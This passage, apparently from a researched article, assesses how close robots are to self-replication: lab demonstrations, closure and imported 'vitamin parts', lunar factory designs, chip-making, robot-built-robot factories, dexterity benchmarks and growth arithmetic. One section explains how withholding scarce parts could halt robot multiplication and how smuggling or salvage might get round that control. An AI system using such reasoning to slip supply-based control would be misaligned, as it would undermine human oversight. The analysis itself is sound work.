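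The diagram shows only how the modules connect, so a seal with a dead battery or no software would also have the right diagram. This is presumably why the operator drove the offspring around afterwards. The condition also doesn't require the offspring to copy itself. The new seal has the same hardware as its parent, so it could probably do so with an operator's help, but nobody has tried.

Each robot shape has one reported success. Zhang and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they have not published how many attempts failed or how long a copy takes. The bar robots failed more often than they succeeded, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. The group now plans repeated trials, a second generation, and sensors to replace the operator.

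Replacing the operator looks like the easiest of these improvements. The robot accepts only three commands, its targets are easy to see, and a simple electrical contact could confirm that two modules have joined. Cornell's cubes copied themselves without an operator 21 years earlier. The main advance since then is in mobility. The seal has its own batteries and collects loose spares from the floor, while the cubes needed a powered table and fixed feeding points.

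### How the demonstrations compare

Zykov told Zyga that it is hard to answer yes or no when asked whether a machine replicates itself. The answer depends on how closely the copy resembles the original, how much the surroundings help, and how complex the machine is compared with its parts. His group therefore combined such criteria into a single continuous measure. A single number may not show whether people were needed to steer the robot or make its parts, so the table below scores these separately.

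Autonomy runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: a person steered the robot.
- 1: nobody steered, but people had to help during the process or between generations, beyond laying out parts.
- 2: the robot worked alone in surroundings arranged for it.
- 3: the robot found and assembled its parts alone in ordinary surroundings.

Simplicity of the parts also runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: complete working units, such as a module with its own motor and computer, or a living cell.
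- 1: subassemblies, such as a tread or a gripper.
- 2: single components, such as screws and transistors.
- 3: raw materials.

| Demonstration | Autonomy | Simplicity of parts | Parts in one copy | Generations of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins tracked robot, 2003 (Freitas and Merkle) | 2 | 1 | 4 | At least 2 |
| Cornell cubes, 2005–2007 (Zykov and colleagues) | 2 | 0 | 4 in the 2005 robot | 2 |
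| Six-subsystem robot, 2007 (Lee and Chirikjian) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 reported |
| Frog-cell clusters, 2021 (Kriegman and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | At least 50 cells | 1 or 2; up to 4 from C-shaped parents |
| MIT soldering robot, 2024 (Smith and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Columbia bar robot, 2024 (Wyder and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Columbia seal and trilobite, 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 5 and 3 | 1 |

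The newest robots score lowest on autonomy, partly because they attempt harder tasks, such as collecting loose parts. The parts robots build from have not become more basic either, and no robot in the table uses parts simpler than subassemblies. Replicators made from simpler blocks exist in computer simulations, but the simulated world of *Mechanical Self-replication* has no gravity, its glued joints never break, and its supply of blocks is essentially unlimited.

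The number of parts also limits these robots' scores on Chirikjian's degree of self-replication. If complexity means the number of components, a machine made of five parts can be at most five times as complex as its most complex part. The seal therefore scores at most 5 and the Cornell tower at most 4, both below Chirikjian's own estimate for artificial replicators.

More generations would be less impressive than they sound as long as people supply the modules, and the copying would end when people stopped. A copy several generations later would be as good as the original seal because all its modules would come from the same workshop, not because the seals had copied anything accurately.

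To produce one offspring, the parent seal has to dock with five modules and pull away from the result. Those modules arrive with ten motors, five batteries, five computers and fifty magnets already inside them, so nearly all the difficult work of making a robot is done before the parent starts.

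## Which parts could robots not make for themselves?

If robots had to make their own modules from raw materials, computer chips would probably be the hardest part to make, followed by precision bearings, sensors and strong magnets. These parts weigh little, so a group of robots could make nearly all of a new robot by mass and still need a delivery from outside to finish it.

### What closure measures

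Closure is the share of a machine's parts, materials and energy that the machine system can produce for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, consider matter, energy and information separately. A system has matter closure if it can obtain and shape every material it needs, and energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form. To check the parts, an engineer would take apart every machine in the system and determine whether the system could make each part.

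Information closure means that the system can control all this work by itself. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada who works on lunar replicators, adds in a set of slides that the machine must store and process its own specification. A lunar factory that people ran from Earth could have full closure in matter and energy but not in information. Freitas and Merkle cite internet viruses, which copy themselves with nobody in control, as proof that full information closure is possible, though a virus copies only software.

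A system must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* checks a published design for a robotic space industry whose first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes. By the design's figures, the set would print 24.5 tonnes of parts a year, about three times its mass. If the printers ran at a fifth of the planned speed, had power 40% of the time instead of 70%, and spoiled a fifth of their output, they would make 2.2 tonnes a year. The set would then need more than three years to print its own mass in parts.

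Closing one gap can open others. If a system cannot make ball bearings, its designers can add a grinding machine, but the grinding machine has parts of its own. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of parts stays finite only if each part adds fewer than one new part on average. If *a* is that average,

final number of parts = starting number ÷ (1 − *a*)

A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if *a* is 0.5 and to 10,000 if *a* is 0.9. If *a* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

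### Why a high percentage can mislead

Closure by mass counts a kilogram of soil the same as a kilogram of chips. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates that shielding one hectare of a Martian base from radiation would take about 63,000 tonnes of local material. If the base also needed 10 tonnes of imported electronics, it would be 99.98% local by mass, but nobody could build a second one without another 10 tonnes of electronics. The paper lists valves, seals, precision bearings, sensors, motors and solar cells among the early imports, and notes that extra structural material cannot replace a missing sensor.

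The machinery that makes the parts also has to be supplied. In one of the paper's examples, a plant beyond Earth makes 100 tonnes of products a year and imports 10 tonnes of feedstock and supplies. Over ten years, deliveries from Earth would total 1,000 tonnes without the plant and 284 tonnes with it. The 284 tonnes include 100 tonnes of feedstock and supplies, and the rest is the plant, its power supply and its spares. If the plant takes three years to reach full output, deliveries rise to 419 tonnes.

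Microchips are the extreme case, because producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment, according to an analyst named Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, who put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1. Importing chips therefore adds almost nothing to a cargo compared with the tons of equipment needed to make them on site. Friedman says this puts microelectronics at the top of everyone's list of "vitamin parts", the light but difficult parts that a system gets from outside, just as people get vitamin C from food because their bodies cannot make it.

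### NASA's lunar factory

In a 1980 NASA summer study, reported in Freitas and Gilbreath's volume, a team designed a factory that would copy itself from lunar soil. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar cells. It would then make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy. Robots would dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid. Other sections would cast parts from iron, aluminium and molten basalt, trim them with lasers and assemble them. The factory would draw about 1.7 megawatts.

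The team did not calculate the 100 tonnes or the one year. It chose the mass partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed it, and partly because a former head of NASA had used the figure in public. It then estimated the mass of each subsystem, for a total of 63 to 146 tonnes. Most of that range comes from the chemical plant, estimated at 15 to 76 tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle, which seems about right for work done in one summer.

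According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information. The 90–96% closure that later writers sometimes attribute to the study came from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. On paper, the factory would import no parts after the seed had landed and would even make its own chips. Freitas and Merkle put the chip plant at 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts, although the study's summary table gives only 3 tonnes for electronics.

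The team did most of its arithmetic on chemical elements. For each element, the amount of soil the factory must process to make a kilogram of machine is

soil needed = share of the element in the machine ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

The study's soil is 13.2% iron and contains 38 parts per million of neodymium, the metal in the strongest permanent magnets. The team assumed the factory would recover 93% of every element. If a machine were half iron, each kilogram of it would take about 4 kilograms of soil to make. If the machine were also 1% neodymium, each kilogram would take about 280 kilograms of soil.

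A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to reach full closure. The team cut the list to 18 elements and the soil to 45 kilograms by designing out the rare elements. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would give 90% closure, so most of the soil is needed for the last 10%. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to import the final 5–10%, and name chips, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely vitamin parts.

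Robots could have all the elements a part needs and still be unable to make it. A heap of sand, for example, contains enough silicon for many chips, but turning that silicon into chips is much harder than collecting the sand.

### What it takes to make a chip

A chip starts as quartz, which an electric furnace heats with carbon to around 2,000 °C. The carbon removes the oxygen and leaves impure silicon. A chemical plant combines this silicon with hydrogen and chlorine, distils the product, and turns it back into silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. Another plant melts the pure silicon in a quartz crucible and slowly pulls out a single crystal. Saws then cut the crystal into thin wafers.

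The chip factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, and then etches away or adds material where the pattern allows. It repeats this layer by layer, in hundreds of steps over weeks or months, and needs extremely clean air and water throughout. For the finest patterns, the projector uses extreme ultraviolet light, which it makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. One such projector from the Dutch company ASML weighs well over 100 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed.

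Each step depends on another industry. The projector needs mirrors and lasers, the furnaces need electrodes and linings, and the chemical plant needs pumps and valves that survive corrosive gases. Nearly all of these machines also contain chips, so a system would need a stock of chips before it could make its own. On the Moon, even the first furnace would be a problem, because the soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, according to NASA.

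Some robot parts, such as motor controllers, can use decades-old chip designs, which a simpler factory could make than the most advanced chips require. However, a robot with the onboard autonomy to run a factory would probably need a powerful processor. A satellite link could move that processing to a distant computer, but that computer would need powerful chips too.

Full closure is possible at some size. Friedman points out that all the factories in the United States can together build more factories. Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and limestone, made its own steel, glass and engines, and came close to making every part of a car. It covered 1,100 acres and had 100 miles of internal railway. But making all the parts of a car is easier than making all the parts of the plant that builds it, and River Rouge's cars had no electronics.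 Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

### Can robots do without chips?

Some designers have tried to replace the difficult parts with cruder ones. NASA funded a six-month study of Chirikjian's lunar factory in 2003–2004. The finished factory would cover about a square kilometre and have robots, a refinery, a parts workshop, a solar power system and electromagnetic guns for launching cargo. According to Freitas and Merkle, the first delivery would weigh only 5 to 10 tonnes and consist of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels, which people on Earth would use to build the rest by remote control.

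Relays and vacuum tubes would control the robots. Early computers used thousands of vacuum tubes, which are sealed glass bulbs that switch or amplify a current. Besides building self-copying robots, Chirikjian's group tested the casting of a simple motor with stand-in materials, assembled small computers from individual logic gates and partly demonstrated a way to sort lunar soil without water. The group never joined these pieces into a system that turned soil into a robot. The final report judged the architecture feasible with technology expected within ten to forty years.

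Ellery has gone furthest in proposing lunar substitutes. In Space.com's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, he says that making solid-state electronics on the Moon would be "virtually impossible". His *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (2017) therefore lists a lunar replacement for each material. Vacuum tubes made of glass, nickel and tungsten would replace chips, electromagnets would replace rare-earth magnets, and glass, ceramic and silicone would insulate the wires. Some of the metals would have to come from buried asteroid fragments.

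Vacuum tubes are a poor substitute where a robot needs a lot of computing. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, had about 18,000 of them, weighed roughly 27 tonnes and could do less than a pocket calculator. Ellery hopes small analogue neural networks will be enough. These are circuits that respond directly to sensors instead of running a program. His group used one with two artificial neurons to steer a desktop rover around obstacles, but as of 2017 the group had not yet printed any electronics.

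Researchers have had more success with motors. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes a working motor from Ellery's group in which every part was made by some form of 3D printing. The rotor is plastic filled with iron particles. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States printed the magnets from neodymium-iron-boron powder in nylon. The coils were the hardest part, because printable conductive plastic would melt at the motor's voltage. The researchers instead used a cutting machine to slice copper foil into ribbons, which they wound by hand, but the ribbons were so wide that only 17 turns fitted on each pole.

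The motor reached about 700 revolutions per minute, and the paper calls it "too inferior for practical utility", mostly because its coils were weak. A second version with printed magnets and rotor but ordinary copper wire ran at 54% of the speed of the commercial motor it imitated. The researchers used three printing methods and assembled the motor by hand. They bought the filament, foil and magnet powder, so the experiment did not test making those materials from ore.

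In 2017, Ellery expected a working prototype of a self-copying printer within six years. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) still calls self-replication a near-term capability. That looks optimistic, since the work had produced only one weak motor after eight years.

Other designs rely on a limited supply of imports. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that prints its own mechanical parts from a metal clay and carries several sets of electronics from Earth for its offspring. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) would build mechanically controlled helpers with 18th- and 19th-century methods. It claims 100% closure "until the 'vitamins' are exhausted", but a system that needs these imports does not have full closure.

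Imports can also shrink in stages. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) gives figures for the plan mentioned earlier, which starts with machines that cannot copy themselves. About 12 tonnes would land on the Moon over some 20 years, and the industry would end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or far more if it grew faster. This looks more realistic than landing a complete replicator, but the last stage, full closure, still requires a way to make electronics.

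### A metallurgist's objections

Peter Marinko, who had worked in industrial process engineering, argues in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (July 2026) that discussions of self-copying spacecraft skip over the hardest step with a phrase such as "mines local material and builds a copy". He raises four problems.

- **Concentrating ore.** On Earth this relies on gravity, water and air, which an asteroid lacks. Magnetic and electrostatic sorting might work there, but nobody has shown either at industrial scale in microgravity, and fine, charged dust makes both harder.
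- **Smelting.** Metal production needs carbon or hydrogen to strip oxygen from the ore, and furnaces need heat-resistant linings, called refractories. Making a furnace lining takes a furnace.
- **The missing few percent.** These are the hardest parts to make, including chips, bearings, sensors and even the insulation on wires, which is nearly always a plastic from the petrochemical industry.
- **Ageing.** A probe might travel for tens of thousands of years, while engineers have only about 50 years of experience with working spacecraft.

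Marinko writes about interstellar probes, so not all of this applies to robots on Earth, which would have gravity, water and air, and no long voyage. The second and third problems remain, although these robots could avoid much of the second by using furnaces that people had already built.

The best reply to the objection about insulation is that wire can be insulated without plastic. NASA's flowchart includes a machine that spins basalt into thread and wraps it around aluminium wire, and Ellery lists several other materials. Readers of Marinko's article added that some asteroids contain carbon and water, from which a chemical plant could make methane and then plastics. Marinko concedes that mineral insulation exists but considers it brittle, heavy and hard to apply to fine wire, drawbacks that would make a robot worse but not impossible to build.

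NASA's flowchart also includes a kiln for making refractories. If the seed arrives with a working furnace, it only has to make a new lining before the old one wears out, so the circular dependency Marinko describes need not stop the factory. But he asks for a process flowsheet with the quantities that enter and leave every step, and the flowchart mostly shows the order of the steps. Whether the factory could replace its linings in time is still unknown.

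The replies are much weaker on chips. Marinko calls a modern chip factory arguably the most complex thing people have built, with tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and says that shrinking it into a 100-tonne seed "may be the entire problem". *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that a machine industry on Mars would not obviously lack any basic material, and that it could import high-value components for a long time while its own supply chains matured. This is a fair answer to the claim that full closure is impossible, but Marinko agrees that physics allows it. He is worried about high-precision supply chains, which the paper includes in its own list of limits.

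### How far would imported parts go?

Suppose a 100-kilogram robot can build copies of itself with 95% closure by mass. Each copy needs 5 kilograms of imported parts. Growing from 1 robot to 1,024 takes ten doublings and 1,023 copies, so

imports = 1,023 copies × 100 kg × 0.05 = 5,115 kg

or about 5.1 tonnes. The same growth at other levels of closure would need the following imports.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for 1,023 copies |
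|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 kg | 10.2 tonnes |
| 95% | 5 kg | 5.1 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 kg | 1.0 tonne |
| 99.9% | 0.1 kg | 0.1 tonne |

Whoever supplies those parts can stop the growth. At 95% closure, the robots could make only 200 copies if deliveries ended after 1 tonne. A stockpile would not delay this for long, because the last doubling, from 512 robots to 1,024, uses half of all the imports. Twice the stock would therefore allow only one more doubling. Ten further doublings, to about a million robots, would take more than 5,200 tonnes of imports.

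The scarcest part limits replication more than the total mass does. If a warehouse holds enough bearings for 10,000 robots but enough motor controllers for only 300, the robots can make 300 copies. A supplier who controlled one essential part, such as a chip or a reducer (the precision gearbox in a robot's joint), could therefore stop the growth by withholding it.

Suppliers already have some power over people who build robots because they can withhold parts. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the motors, sensors and wiring in robots assembled in the United States still largely come from abroad. But cutting off parts would stop existing robots only slowly, since they would keep running until they wore out.

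The supplier's control also weakens as closure rises. At 99.9%, a copy needs only 100 grams of imports, which a smuggler could post in an envelope or a robot could perhaps salvage from discarded electronics. Freitas and Gilbreath foresaw a similar problem in 1982. They considered selling "mule" factories that could not copy themselves because they lacked some vital process or piece of software, but they expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the missing ability.

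## How much of the work of building robots do robots do today?

Robots now do some of the carrying and assembly in factories that build robots. People work beside them and fit the most delicate parts. Components such as hands and computers can arrive ready-made, as did the modules used by the laboratory robots that copied themselves. Robots quickly got better at using their hands in the second half of 2026, but nobody appears to have convincingly shown them doing the mining, building, wiring and machine repair that a robot industry would need to run without people.

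### Three factories where robots help build robots

UBTech began production at a new plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives its planned capacity as more than 10,000 humanoids a year. Two models of UBTech's Cruzr robot unstack, load and carry goods there alongside human staff. The plant also makes Cruzrs, so in a limited sense these robots help to build more Cruzrs.

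The Cruzrs don't appear to do the assembly. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) lists the assembly equipment as robot arms that can work safely next to people, power-assisted manipulators, driverless carts and workbenches that rotate 360 degrees. A power-assisted manipulator usually carries the weight of a part while a worker guides it, which suggests that people still do some of the fitting. Each finished robot is then tested for more than four hours. Gasgoo doesn't mention any production of motors, batteries or chips at the plant. It also doesn't say how many people work there, which would be the best measure of how much labour the robots replace.

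The ten minutes in Gasgoo's headline is the time between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one. Each robot is tested for four hours, so at least 24 would be in testing at any moment when the line ran at full speed. At that rate, a plant working one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year would make 12,000 robots, which is roughly the planned capacity.

*Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says only that a robot "can" leave the line every ten minutes, which doesn't show how many the plant actually makes. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened, so 10,000 a year would be more than five times that rate. The planned total includes wheeled robots as well as two-legged ones, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente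 de robots humanoïdes* (2026).

The Chinese carmaker XPeng started a production line for its IRON humanoid four days before UBTech's plant opened. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that XPeng says it has automated more than 80% of the line's core processes. This would be a large step, because humanoid makers have mostly relied on small batches and semi-manual assembly. But XPeng decides which processes count as core, and the rest may take the most labour. The IRONs don't seem to build one another. XPeng plans to use the first ones to receive customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items.

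XPeng has yet to begin regular production on its robot line. When the line launched in September, Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) reported one finished robot, and XPeng was aiming for mass production by the end of the year. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November the company had moved the date to January 2027. XPeng expects the line to make one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. That would be about 48,000 a year on a single shift.

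The division of labour between robots and people is clearest at Agile Robots, a company that grew out of German aerospace research. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes lines in Munich where robots assemble other robots, while people still handle "the trickiest bits like hands and final assembly". This is a journalist's account, whereas nearly everything known about the two Chinese plants comes from the companies themselves.

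Agile also buys some of the hardest parts to make. A research version of its Agile ONE humanoid has hands from Wuji, a Shenzhen company, and computing from the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026). TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026) reports that Agile's chief executive plans to make 1,000 to 2,000 compact humanoids next year.

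Even a fully automated assembly line would leave most of the work to other factories. Suppose assembly accounts for a tenth of all the labour in a robot, from mining onwards (an invented figure). Machines that did 80% of the assembly would then do 8% of the total. Robots also work in many of the factories that make motors and chips, so their total share is higher than assembly alone would suggest, but nobody seems to have measured it.

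### What can robots do with their hands?

Robots will have to become more dexterous to take over the jobs that people still do on these lines. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new model for controlling robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, one that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements.

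Its best-known result comes from working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, one in Hungary and one in Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, an Apollo 2 humanoid from the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. One model tracked the whole job and another controlled the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time.

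The test shows that a humanoid can sort known parts on a real production line. The robot didn't have to fasten, wire or adjust anything. Google hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, how long the job took or how fast the line was moving. A robot that succeeded 24 times out of 25 would score 96%, but that result would also be compatible with a true success rate of only about 80%. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket rather than a full container, the robot would fill a container of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96^20).

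Audi is testing the Agile ONE on almost the same job at a laboratory in Ingolstadt, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026). Carmakers apparently consider sorting parts the job humanoids are closest to being ready for.

Success varies much more between individual tasks. The table's figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5 come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), and those for its July predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, come from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. All the figures are Google's own. The July tasks used a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements.

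| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |

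Removing a light bulb is easier for a robot than installing one. The old bulb is already in the thread, so the robot only has to grip and turn it. The robot must line up a new bulb before turning it, and its hand hides part of the view. A robot mechanic would often have the same trouble, because it would need to fit new parts as well as remove old ones.

General-purpose language models can also drive robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them control of a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

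OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 scored episodes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model also walked to its goal in every navigation episode. If the navigation episodes all counted as successes, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. In 90 attempts between them, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher, and no attempt at the laundry ended with anything in the washing machine.

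This is a good test of whether a model can learn a job from a little practice and then do it somewhere else, and the conveyor task is close to a real assembly step. But a simulation only approximates friction and contact, and a success rate in simulation doesn't measure how long a real hand would last. None of the tasks involved driving a screw, connecting a cable or finding a fault in a machine.

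These results may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve during that year, but it rose sharply in the following three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An 80% success rate is also a low standard for a factory, since it allows one failure in five attempts.

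### Is touch or control the main limit?

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, has argued that human dexterity depends on touch and that robots will not acquire it by learning mainly from video. He is also sceptical of language models as robot brains. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he says in an article by Samuel Greengard, quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*

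Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, takes the opposite view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder argues that hardware is not the bottleneck because people have long done skilled work through crude machines. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. People have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable. Binder reasons that if a person can do a job through such a device, a robot with the same device mainly lacks competent control.

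The split hook is a weaker example than it looks, because its wearer can feel the pull of the cable and has a lifetime's experience of how objects behave. But recent results favour Binder on several tasks that seemed to need touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do both with cameras alone. A person teleoperated the robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model then learned from the recordings.

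Training by teleoperation also offers a way to test whether control or hardware is the limit. If a person can do a job through the robot and the software can't, the limit is control. If the person fails too, the limit is probably the hand or its sensors. A robot can learn this way only the tasks that a person has first done through it, so its hardware is already known to be good enough for those tasks.

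Software alone can make a large difference. Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the toolbox lid 93% of the time, while an earlier model, presumably using the same hands, never managed it. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, a language model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once told to hold it by the handles, the model used the same two hands to lift it properly, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

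The same contest partly supports Brooks. Language models beat a specialised robot controller at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Anthropic likewise found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do better when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that slow reasoning and internet delays leave long gaps between the models' commands, which would be a serious problem when a part starts to slip. Still, Brooks's statement that language has nothing to do with the hard problems now looks too strong, because language models hold the top two places in Playground's November ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

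Feedback from touch or a camera also matters. When the RoboColiseum researchers stopped telling a model how far its movements had missed their targets, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. A camera can supply such feedback on an open workbench, but it is much less useful when a robot has to reach behind a panel and feel whether a plug has clicked into place.

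Binder's case is stronger for work that engineers can arrange to suit robots, such as by leaving parts in view or mounting a screwdriver on an arm so that no hand has to hold it. Brooks's concern is stronger for repair, where the robot has to work on a machine in whatever condition it finds it. The short life of robot hands is a separate hardware problem that better control and better touch would not fully solve.

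Binder's argument is also about a future AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. He accepts that current systems are not close to this and that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist.

### Jobs with no convincing demonstration yet

Driverless trucks already haul ore at some mines, but a mine also needs someone to replace worn crusher plates, free jammed conveyors and change the plan when the rock differs from the survey. Nobody appears to have shown that robots can keep a mine and its ore-processing plant running for long without people.

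In construction, too, machines can do single tasks but not the whole job. They can lay bricks or weld beams where people have prepared the site, and MIT's soldering robots built a short beam together. A new robot factory would need foundations, a roof, pipes, ventilation and a heavy power supply, and its builders would have to install and align the production machines. Robots that couldn't do all this would be limited to the factories that people had already built.

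Chip plants would be harder still. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries plans to start testing Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid in early 2027 (Le Fil Robotique, *Le robot humanoïde Atlas de Boston Dynamics sera testé dans une usine*, 2026). Success would show that a humanoid can do useful work in an existing chip plant, but not that robots could build such a plant or maintain its machines.

Wiring is difficult because a cable changes shape when the robot touches it. The robot has to find the loose end, guide it past other parts without snagging and push the connector in far enough without bending a pin. Laundry also changes shape when handled, and no model in Artificial Analysis' test could load it. DeepMind's July result of 44% for tying a rubbish bag is more encouraging, but a robot contains many connections and a single bad one can stop it. A fault may also appear only later, when vibration shakes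 a connector loose.

Repairing a machine involves most of these difficulties, and the robot must also work out what is wrong. For a convincing demonstration, researchers would hide different faults in a set of ordinary robots and leave another robot to find them, replace the parts and return the machines to work. They would also have to publish every failure, including any machines that the repair robot damaged further.

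## How fast could robots multiply if they did all the work?

If AI could do all the work that people now do in mines, factories and construction, the number of robots could probably double about once a year, after several slower years at the start. Two forecasts give roughly this rate. Both assume this kind of AI, which does not yet exist, and both describe a whole economy building a second one, including its steelworks, power stations and chip plants, rather than a single robot building another.

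The basic arithmetic needs only two numbers. Suppose each robot adds *b* new robots a year, and a share *d* of all robots wears out each year. Then

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (*b* − *d*)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If *b* is 1 and *d* is 0.3, the number of robots doubles in about a year. An average robot then lasts 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 years, and makes 3.3 copies in that time. The population grows only if each robot makes more than one copy in its lifetime.

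Durability matters most when copying is slow. If *b* is 0.4, extending the robots' lifespan from 3.3 years to five cuts the doubling time from about seven years to about three and a half. If *b* is 3, the same extension cuts it only from 3.1 months to 3.0.

Estimating *b* is the hard part, because the estimate has to cover factories, mines and power stations as well as robots. Robots can keep up a given rate of copying only if all of these grow as fast as they do.

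### How fast can people build robots?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how fast robot production could grow with people in charge. It mostly leaves out robots that build robots, so its figures show where a robot economy would start.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
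| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. But the trend continued into 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, up 432% from a year earlier. At that rate, shipments double about every five months.

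Half-year counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely, though. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one count of 19,100 for the whole world and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments above 40,000. Even the lowest of these counts exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025.

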